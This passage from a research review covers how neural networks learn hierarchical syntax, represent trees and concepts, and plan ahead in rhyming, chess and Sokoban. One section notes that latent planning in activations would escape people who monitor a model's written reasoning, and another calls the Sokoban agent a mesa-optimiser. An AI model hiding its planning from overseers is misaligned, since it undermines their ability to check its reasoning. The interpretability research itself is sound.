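The search used 100 of the test sentences to decide which heads to keep, so it might have created these rules itself, but two controls count against this. The same search found nothing in networks with random weights. It also found no heads for the order rule in a network trained on 10,000 extra questions that only the tree rule gets right, even after the researchers tried 128 settings of the search. The evidence is less clear for networks with a single head per layer. They got about 70 per cent right on average, but the search usually found neither rule in them.

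### Sentences with a clause in the middle

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, looked for the kind of training sentence that leads networks to learn hierarchical structure instead of surface order. They suspected centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does in the unicorn example. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the waiting dogs, the extra clause comes at the end.

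The training questions have to fit both rules, so they can't contain centre-embedded subjects. Qin and colleagues therefore varied only the statements that the network copied. One training set had no such statements, another had only right-branching ones, and a third had only centre-embedded ones. They trained 50 transformers on each set, using the same 50 random seeds.

All the networks got 100 per cent of the familiar questions right. When the training set had no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the tree rule, as tested on the unfamiliar questions, whether or not the set included right-branching statements. With centre-embedded statements, the networks strongly favoured the tree rule. They had never seen a question that contradicted the order rule, so they must have learned something from statements and applied it to questions.

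Copying a statement can teach a language model something about syntax because the model has to predict the statement word by word before it can copy it. In "my unicorn does move", the auxiliary comes straight after its subject, so a network can predict "does" instead of "do" from the previous word. In a centre-embedded sentence, it has to connect the auxiliary to a noun on the other side of a clause that can vary in length. This would also help explain why the loss on the statement matters, since a network that learns only from its answers can take the auxiliary from the input without identifying what it agrees with.

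The tense task is harder to explain this way. In its training sentences, the subject and the noun that comes between it and the verb are always both singular or both plural, so the nearest noun reliably predicts the verb's form even when a clause separates the subject from the verb. Centre-embedded sentences still helped. When they made up 5 per cent of the training set, most seeds did worse than chance on unfamiliar right-branching sentences. As the share rose to 50 per cent, most seeds came to succeed on both kinds. Qin and colleagues argue that a centre-embedded sentence requires tracking two subjects and two verbs at once, and that a tree is an efficient way to do this.

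### When the seed decides

Most text contains both kinds of sentence, so Qin and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures. Each training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, with different proportions of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. They tested the networks every 2,000 steps and measured how much accuracy on the unfamiliar questions changed from one test to the next:

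$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests. A network that swings between 20 and 80 per cent has a value near 60 percentage points, and one that has settled on a rule has a value near zero.

All the stable networks ended near 0 or 100 per cent, whatever the mixture. When 10 per cent of the statements were right-branching, some stable seeds followed the tree rule and others the order rule. More seeds were unstable on mixed data, and less stable networks followed either rule less consistently. Accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect, and the training loss looked the same for every seed. An average over seeds is a poor summary of these experiments because a mean of 50 per cent may not describe any of the networks.

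Variety matters too. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct syntax trees among the statements, treating sentences that differ only in vocabulary as one tree. They did this first with centre-embedded statements only:

| Distinct syntax trees | What the networks do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Memorise: stable, but with no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Swing between rules |
| 50 or more | Settle on the tree rule |

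The networks that memorised moved the main auxiliary in sentence patterns they had seen, but not in new ones. In a second experiment, 99 per cent of the statements were right-branching, and variety among the remaining 1 per cent made the networks settle on the order rule. So greater variety pushes a network from memorising towards a general rule, much as more tasks did in the regression experiments, and the share of centre-embedded sentences determines which rule it learns.

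Qin and colleagues think structural grokking comes from the same competition. The original training set mixes the two kinds of statement, and networks trained on only one kind learned a rule right away, without a late switch.

These networks had a vocabulary of 72 words, and ordinary text contains many more clues to syntax. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) sorts such clues into two groups and removes each in turn from training corpora. One group is sentences in which a noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, and the other is sentences with clauses nested beyond a chosen depth. Some evidence may remain even then, because agreement in grammatical gender, for example, can be evidence for the same rule. A language model trained on ordinary text is therefore unlikely to lack evidence for tree rules, though it also sees many sentences for which a shortcut is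 enough.

### How many examples does a hierarchy take?

In the grammar tasks, a network can learn a shortcut instead of the tree rule. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data with no such shortcut to study how many examples a network needs to learn a hierarchy at all.

The Random Hierarchy Model generates data from the top down. It starts with a class label and replaces it with a short string of high-level symbols, then replaces each symbol with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for a fixed number of levels. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and must predict the class. Every symbol has several possible replacements, called synonyms because they all stand for the same thing, and no string stands for two things. A program draws the replacement rules at random once and uses them for all the data.

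For deep networks, the number of training examples needed was approximately

$$P^{*} \simeq n_c\, m^{L}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of synonyms for each symbol and $L$ the number of levels. $P^{*}$ is the size of the training set at which the network's error falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms and 3 levels,

$$P^{*} \simeq 8\times 8^3 = 8\times 512 = 4{,}096$$

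If each symbol turns into two symbols at the level below, the bottom row has $2^3 = 8$ symbols and there are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network therefore learns the task from about one input in 4,096. A fourth level would raise the requirement to 32,768 examples and the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

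### How a network finds synonyms

A deep network can find synonyms by their association with the classes. Suppose the pairs "ab" and "cd" both stand for the hidden symbol X, while "ef" stands for Y, and suppose X often comes first in inputs of class 1. Then inputs that start with "ab" often belong to class 1, and inputs that start with "cd" do so equally often, because the choice of synonym doesn't affect the class. Inputs that start with "ef" will usually have a different distribution of classes. A learner that groups pairs by their classes will put "ab" and "cd" together without being told about X.

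Gradient descent does this automatically, at least in a simplified network that looks at a single pair. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that the first training step changes the response of hidden unit $h$ to the pair $\mu$ by

$$\Delta f_h(\mu) = \sum_{\alpha} a_{h,\alpha}\left(\frac{\hat{N}(\mu;\alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\frac{\hat{N}(\mu)}{P}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples, $\hat{N}(\mu)$ is the number that contain the pair, $\hat{N}(\mu;\alpha)$ is the number of those in class $\alpha$, and $a_{h,\alpha}$ is a random output weight. The change depends on the pair only through these counts. Synonyms have nearly the same counts when there are enough examples, so the network ends up responding to them in the same way.

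The law follows from asking how many examples are enough. With 8 symbols at each level there are 64 possible pairs. Among 4,096 examples, a particular pair appears at a particular position about 8 times in each class. Chance alone makes a count of 8 vary by about $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 35 per cent. The real differences between pairs that are not synonyms are also about 35 per cent in this case, so a smaller training set would hide them in the noise. In general, with $v$ symbols at each level, the noise equals the real differences when

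$$\left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2} = \left(\frac{m^L}{m v}\right)^{-1/2}$$

and solving for $P$ gives $n_c m^L$. The size of the vocabulary cancels out.

Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can represent each pair of symbols by a single code, which turns a row of eight symbols into four codes. Repeating this gives two codes and then the class. To test whether trained networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the activations changed. In networks trained on enough examples, swaps at the lowest level made almost no difference from the second layer onwards, and swaps one level up made almost none from the third. This insensitivity appeared at the training-set size at which the error fell. It is close to the definition of an abstraction, since one internal code represents several surface forms.

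They also changed the rules so that every pair occurred equally often in every class. The data were just as hierarchical as before, but the networks still performed close to chance, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. So depth and a hierarchical task are not enough for a network to learn the hierarchy, and low-level patterns must also correlate with the class.

### From the model to language

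Later work has removed some of the differences between the original model and language. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, replaced the class with the last token of the sequence, so the network predicts a token, as a language model does. The hints now come from correlations between tokens, which typically weaken by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ with each link of the tree that separates them. Moving two tokens' common ancestor up one level adds two links between them, which makes their correlation $m$ times weaker. Weaker correlations take more data to detect, so networks discover the tree from the bottom up as the training set grows. Transformers needed more data than convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere and can pool evidence from different positions.

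*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses data in which some rules are much more common than others, as in real text. This changed how quickly error fell with more data in classification, but in next-token prediction the hierarchy still determined the rate. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025), transformers trained on such data first memorised their training sequences, then handled new sequences of the same kind, and finally new combinations of rules, while their layers became more specialised.

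In all these experiments the shape of the tree was fixed, so a network never had to work out which symbols belong together. Readers of English do have to. In "the complex houses married soldiers", "the complex houses" looks like a noun phrase until it turns out that "houses" is the verb. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let each symbol turn into either two or three others, which creates ambiguities of this kind. Their estimate for large vocabularies has the same form as the earlier law:

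$$P^{*} \simeq \left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$$

The number of classes is now $v$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-part and three-part synonyms, and $p_2$ is the probability that a symbol splits in two. If $p_2$ is one half, each extra level multiplies the data requirement by $8m_2$, compared with $m$ for the fixed tree. Ambiguity increases the amount of data needed, but the increase remains manageable. As the vocabulary grew, the data needed by both convolutional networks and transformers increased in line with the formula. But with three levels, a transformer needed far more examples than a network designed around two-part and three-part splits.

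Parley and colleagues derived the formula from a learning algorithm of their own. The matching numbers support the conjecture that deep networks do something similar, but don't prove it. Their trees also have the same depth everywhere, so they can't represent a clause inside another clause of the same type, which is the structure that mattered for the question task.

Evidence from real text is more mixed. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how quickly a language model's loss falls with more training data. They used only two measurements of the text, which were how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it matched results from GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two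 collections of text. These results confirm that models pick up longer correlations as training data grows. But they can't show that the models learn a tree structure, because the formula doesn't include one.

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested trees on real text more directly. They built a language model, the tree-gram, that can combine only neighbouring tokens, then neighbouring results, and so on up a tree. On simple stories, it predicted the next token about as well as seems possible for windows of up to roughly 8 tokens. With longer windows, up to 32 tokens, deep transformers did better. Das and colleagues note that poor optimisation could explain the gap. The trees could also explain it, because they depend on a token's position instead of the sentence's grammar. Deep transformers avoid this restriction because attention can connect any two positions.

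### Distances in a tree

A large language model has seen enough text to learn hierarchical structure, but that does not show that it represents this structure in its activations. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer can represent it there, by constructing weights that keep the symbols of a grammar in separate low-dimensional parts of the activations, where a linear probe could tell them apart. How ordinary training would arrive at such weights is an open question.

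In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for tree structure inside models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a drawing of a tree with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. The trees had one or two levels below the root, so at most seven nodes, and the researchers shuffled the numbers each time. The best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason at length, gave exactly the right path for 88.5 per cent of prompts.

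The researchers recorded the activations at each node in the answer and reduced them to the ten directions along which they varied most. They then fitted a projection $B$ so that the distance between two projected activations, $\|Bx_i - Bx_j\|$, matched the number of steps between the nodes in the tree. A second probe predicted each node's depth, the number of steps from the root.

Dawes and colleagues applied the probes trained on the small trees to trees with three or four levels. The distance probe still worked well in the middle and later layers, and it worked better on prompts that the model answered correctly. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true depth. They suggest this is because distance is a local relation between two nodes, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root. However, the depth probe wasn't strong on the small trees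 either, where its best correlation for the 14-billion-parameter model was 0.37.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers removed six directions, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, and had the model answer again. Accuracy collapsed, but the controls make this result harder to interpret. Removing the six directions that varied most during the model's reasoning did about as much damage, and removing the six that varied most across the nodes did more. The probes were limited to the ten most variable directions, so removing six of them removes much of what the model represents at the nodes, including information unrelated to trees. Removing six random directions is also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they will mostly miss whatever is important.

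The results were weaker on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. No tree is given there, so Dawes and colleagues had another language model judge which steps of a solution depend on which earlier ones. In the reasoning model, the probes' best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. The researchers then removed the probes' directions and counted how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on problems they had solved before:

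| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Depth | 3.0 | 18.4 |
| Distance | 5.5 | 33.8 |
| Depth and distance | 4.4 | 39.0 |

The reasoning model had solved 91 per cent of 400 problems, so the difference between 5.5 and 2.7 points is about ten problems. Removing both kinds of direction also did less harm than removing the distance directions alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. The effect in the chat model is much larger. Dawes and colleagues attribute it to a more fragile computation rather than to a better representation of hierarchy.

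### Hierarchies of concepts

The tree task gives the hierarchy in the prompt, whereas Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies that models had learned in training. For example, Tokyo is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. The study covered places, people, organisations, living things and research topics, and kept only facts that the models could answer questions about correctly.

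For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" in one layer to the activation for "Japan" in a later layer. Running the map backwards gives each parent, such as Japan, a direction in the space of its children. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

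In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent 75 per cent of the time. To test whether the model uses them, Sakata and colleagues subtracted one parent's direction and added another's, for example to change "Paris" from part of France to part of Germany. The new parent became more probable than the old one in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random changes of the same size. This test is more specific than removing directions, because general damage to the model would not make one particular wrong answer more likely.

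Directions that identified a concept's parent did not always change the model's answer when altered. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent group of a living thing 80 per cent of the time, but altering them changed the answer in only 12 per cent of cases. Directions learned from one domain often identified parents in another but were much worse at changing the answer there. The models don't seem to have a single direction for "is a kind of" or "is part of" that works in every domain, although the arrangement of concepts within each domain looks similar.

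Sakata and colleagues tested whether changing an item's parent category also changes its higher-level categories. When they edited a model to place Tiberias, a city in Israel, in Morocco, the model also came to favour Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia, without further edits. Edits within a region should leave the higher levels unchanged, and for places they did so about 85 per cent of the time.

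When all three levels should have changed, the model favoured the new country in 30 per cent of cases, the new region in 56 per cent and the new continent in 63 per cent. If the model inferred each level from the one below, the continent could hardly change more often than the country. It seems more likely that the direction for Morocco also contains information about Africa, which the model can use without first identifying the country. The effects of the edits fit the hierarchy, but they may come from overlapping associations rather than from following the links of a tree.

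## Do models plan ahead before they write or move?

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether a model plans ahead, since the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for possible rhymes were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers had expected the model to pick its words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end.

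When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer included a comparison with an animal, so the features affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. When the researchers added a feature for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

The evidence is a few striking examples from one closed model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Researchers have since run similar tests on models with public weights and disagree about how common such planning is.

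### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a definition that makes the disagreement easier to follow. Latent planning is planning that a model does in its activations without writing it out. It matters for safety because people who monitor a model's written reasoning would miss it. The definition has two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or idea causes the model to produce it at a later position, beyond the very next token.
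- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition. But any model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't affect the choice of "is", and the second condition is not met.

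Predicting a future word from the activations meets neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan because each number follows from the last. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, as it did with verb tense in the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues.

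### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a small test of whether a model plans ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". One of the Claude researchers described a similar case, "An astronomer", as planning on a "very, very small scale", in a remark quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

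Hanna and Ameisen gave such prompts to Qwen-3 models of different sizes. All of them chose "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, but "a" is much more common than "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on the cases that called for "an" rose smoothly through the middle sizes and passed 80 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model.

The smaller models failed despite having the answer. In a companion task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, yet they wrote "are 1 dog".

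Hanna and Ameisen looked for the plan itself using transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate one of the model's MLPs with a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. They identified features that were active just before the article and represented the planned word, such as "accountant". When they set these features to zero on prompts the model had got right, "an" became less probable. When they multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong, "an" became much more probable, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help. Where the right article was "a", neither zeroing nor boosting the planned-word features had much effect, probably because a model needs no plan to choose the default.

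A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" feature points in nearly the same direction as the output "an" and so raises its probability directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the feature while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the feature's influence seems to pass through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also planned.

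The middle-sized models seem to have a less reliable version of the same mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

### Couplets without much of a plan

These results concern planning one word ahead, whereas Claude planned a whole line ahead in its couplet. Hanna and Ameisen therefore had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but its features suggest that it has barely planned the ending when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal its approaching end become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

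To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly good rate given how often they rhyme at all.

To test for backward planning, they took the second line written under this intervention and the one written without it, and removed the last word from each. The model then had to finish both lines while the intervention pushed it towards the new rhyme. If it had built the altered line around that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more easily from that line than from the unaltered one, but there was no difference.

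The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In the larger models, a feature for a word such as "night" sometimes became active early enough for the model to prepare a phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring dream". This happened more often in larger models, but only a small minority of the couplets involved such features.

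### Information at the line break

In Claude, the candidate rhymes appeared at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models also keep rhyme information there, and whether they use it.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, the probes did far better. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the first word of the new line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, it was clear only in the largest models.

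Ma and Rui then used activation patching. One pair of prompts ended in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear" as the last word. They copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, a patch at the line break in layer 33 redirected 63 per cent of the rhymes. In early layers, a patch at the rhyme word worked well and one at the line break didn't, but this reversed around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, though probes could decode the rhyme there.

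The contrast is just as clear when all layers are patched at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only this information redirected 57 per cent of the rhymes, about nine tenths of the effect of the best single-layer patch. Patching random sets of heads redirected none.

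These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 78. A second experiment with much more data found the same pattern in all three of the largest models. Ma and Rui's result shows forward planning in Gemma-3-27B, but because they counted only final rhymes, it doesn't show whether the rhyme shaped the words before it.

### Why the rhyming studies disagree

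Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *What's the plan?*, calling implicit planning "universal" after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position. For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the models rhyme without steering.

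However, the last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in every model, and a changed rhyme there is weak evidence of a plan. The activation at "wing" has to encode the sound of "wing" whether or not the model plans. A model that retrieves that sound only when it needs a rhyme would respond to the steering in the same way as one that had selected "sing" in advance. At the line break, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which is consistent with Ma and Rui. The measurements on this point hardly conflict, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call planning.

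Studies conflict on backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the model had chosen the rest of the second line to set up the rhyme, the new word should still tend to rhyme with the missing first line. It did so more often than chance in every model. Lines written while the model was steered toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

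Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible to the model and kept steering while it chose the last word. Either choice could easily mask a weak effect from the rest of the line. The test by Maar and colleagues is more sensitive, but a line can pass it because of two or three words near the end. After "bathed in a golden", most readers would guess "light" without having seen the first line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line, and they mostly influence word choice towards its end. Both sets of results would fit a model that plans over a phrase but not over a whole line.

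The two groups also differ on articles. Maar and colleagues steered answers from one noun to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", and the share of "a" and "an" shifted accordingly in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence of planning than results from boosting a feature for one word, because the difference between questions about elephants and questions about whales may include the article as well as the noun. The questions were also easy, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly.

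### Looking ahead in chess

A chess move often makes sense only because of a later one. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes the knight, White's rook delivers checkmate.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens and gives a probability for every legal move. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't, because such puzzles are more likely to require looking ahead.

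They patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, the square with the largest effect was the destination of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the remaining squares averaged 0.55.

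One attention head carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in that head's attention pattern to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

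Leela's network shows almost the reverse of what the Qwen-3 models show with couplets. Its representation of a future move clearly affects the move it plays now, as backward planning requires. But the network starts over at every new position, so its representation of the third move can't be what makes it play that move two turns later. The two conditions therefore fit language models better than they fit a network like Leela's.

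Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the look-ahead effect to the fifth move and, weakly, to the seventh. Its strength depended heavily on the type of puzzle, for example on whether the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. When there were two good lines, altering the squares that mattered for one often made the network choose the other.

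A network can find the correct move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and cutting the same attention link still made the correct move less probable. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A causal test can therefore show that a network looks ahead without showing that looking ahead decides its move.

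### Plans on the Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no built-in model of how moves change the board. They counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

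The researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start.

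To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way round. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of travel at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent when random vectors were added. When the routes were for pushing a box, it took the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of levels. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

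Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its activations include maps of the board called channels, and in some of these a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Small filters extend these marked squares into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In one level, both routes stayed active after the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

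Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers strengthened its path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4. Altering the channels controlled the agent's own movements better than altering directions found by probes (53 per cent success against 21 per cent), because the probes partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

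Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. The evidence that it searches is strong, since it holds competing routes, discards bad ones and acts on the one that wins, but the evidence that it has an objective of its own is weaker. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet the values in the path channels do not measure length. Short routes usually win because they connect first, so the preference for them seen in the agent's behaviour comes from the timing of the search rather than from a variable that ranks outcomes.

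### Size and the pressure to plan

Larger Qwen-3 models were better at choosing "an", and in three families rhymes were easier to read at the line break in larger models. But size doesn't explain the differences between networks. Leela's network looks several moves ahead with 109 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as the smallest Qwen-3 model. Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, doesn't. The models in these experiments are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so a lack of planning in them is only weak evidence that the leading models don't plan.

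The behavior that training rewards may matter more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate way of preparing for each kind of goal, and that models learn it only after simpler methods stop lowering their loss. Training on text also removes much of the pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its loss rises slightly on that token, but it makes the next prediction from the correct "an". In Sokoban, the agent has to continue from whatever position a bad push creates. Leela's network also learned by imitation, but it imitated the results of a search through future moves, which are hard to match without looking ahead.

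On this account, a larger model plans more because it has capacity left after learning the shortcuts, and a small one can plan if its task leaves it no shortcut. Maar and colleagues' comparison of models of the same size somewhat supports the role of training. Versions with additional training to follow instructions generally scored higher on the planning measures. But they also rhymed better, and the planning measures rise with rhyming ability, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the training improved planning or only rhyming.

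## Does training on actions or rewards separate goals from steps?

The Sokoban agent's routes guided many moves, but each route applied to only one board. A more general hierarchy would separate an agent's goals from the steps used to reach them, so that the agent could pursue the same goal from a new position or arrange familiar goals in a new order. Two studies from 2025 report something like this, one in networks that imitate the movements of other agents and the other in language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The evidence is much stronger for the imitating networks.

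### Routines that run for many steps

Temporal abstraction means acting through reusable routines that each run for many steps. Someone cooking dinner, for example, decides to boil pasta without choosing which muscle to tighten next. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, compares such routines to the functions in a computer program. An agent with a routine for opening doors can explore a building room by room. When it gets a reward, it only has to assign credit to a few decisions instead of thousands of movements, and it can use the routine again in the next building.

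Engineers can supply routines by hand, but agents have struggled to discover them. Klissarov and colleagues note that researchers still don't know what makes a routine good in general, and that one that doesn't fit the task can make exploration worse. Single actions are always enough to produce the best possible behaviour, so routines can't raise the highest achievable reward. A rigid routine may even lower it, for example if it opens doors with a fixed push and one that sticks needs a different push. Discovering routines also takes data and computing time, and the agent must use them often enough to save as much later.

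### Subgoals in a model that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) looked for routines inside networks trained only to predict an agent's next action. They used a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, numbered 0 to 7. An agent had to visit colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong one ended the episode. The tasks combined four subgoals: 0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, and 6 then 7.

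The researchers computed shortest routes for 16 tasks of three subgoals each and trained a transformer on the recorded moves. The recordings contained no rewards and didn't mark which subgoal the agent was pursuing. In a second version, the agent was a simulated four-legged robot, and the network had to predict the forces at its eight joints.

To predict the next move well, a network has to infer where the agent is heading. The accuracy of linear probes at identifying the current subgoal, out of four, rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent near the middle of the transformer. Accuracy was limited because routes to different colours often begin with the same moves, so the early part of a recording may not reveal the subgoal. The probes assigned the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent moved on.

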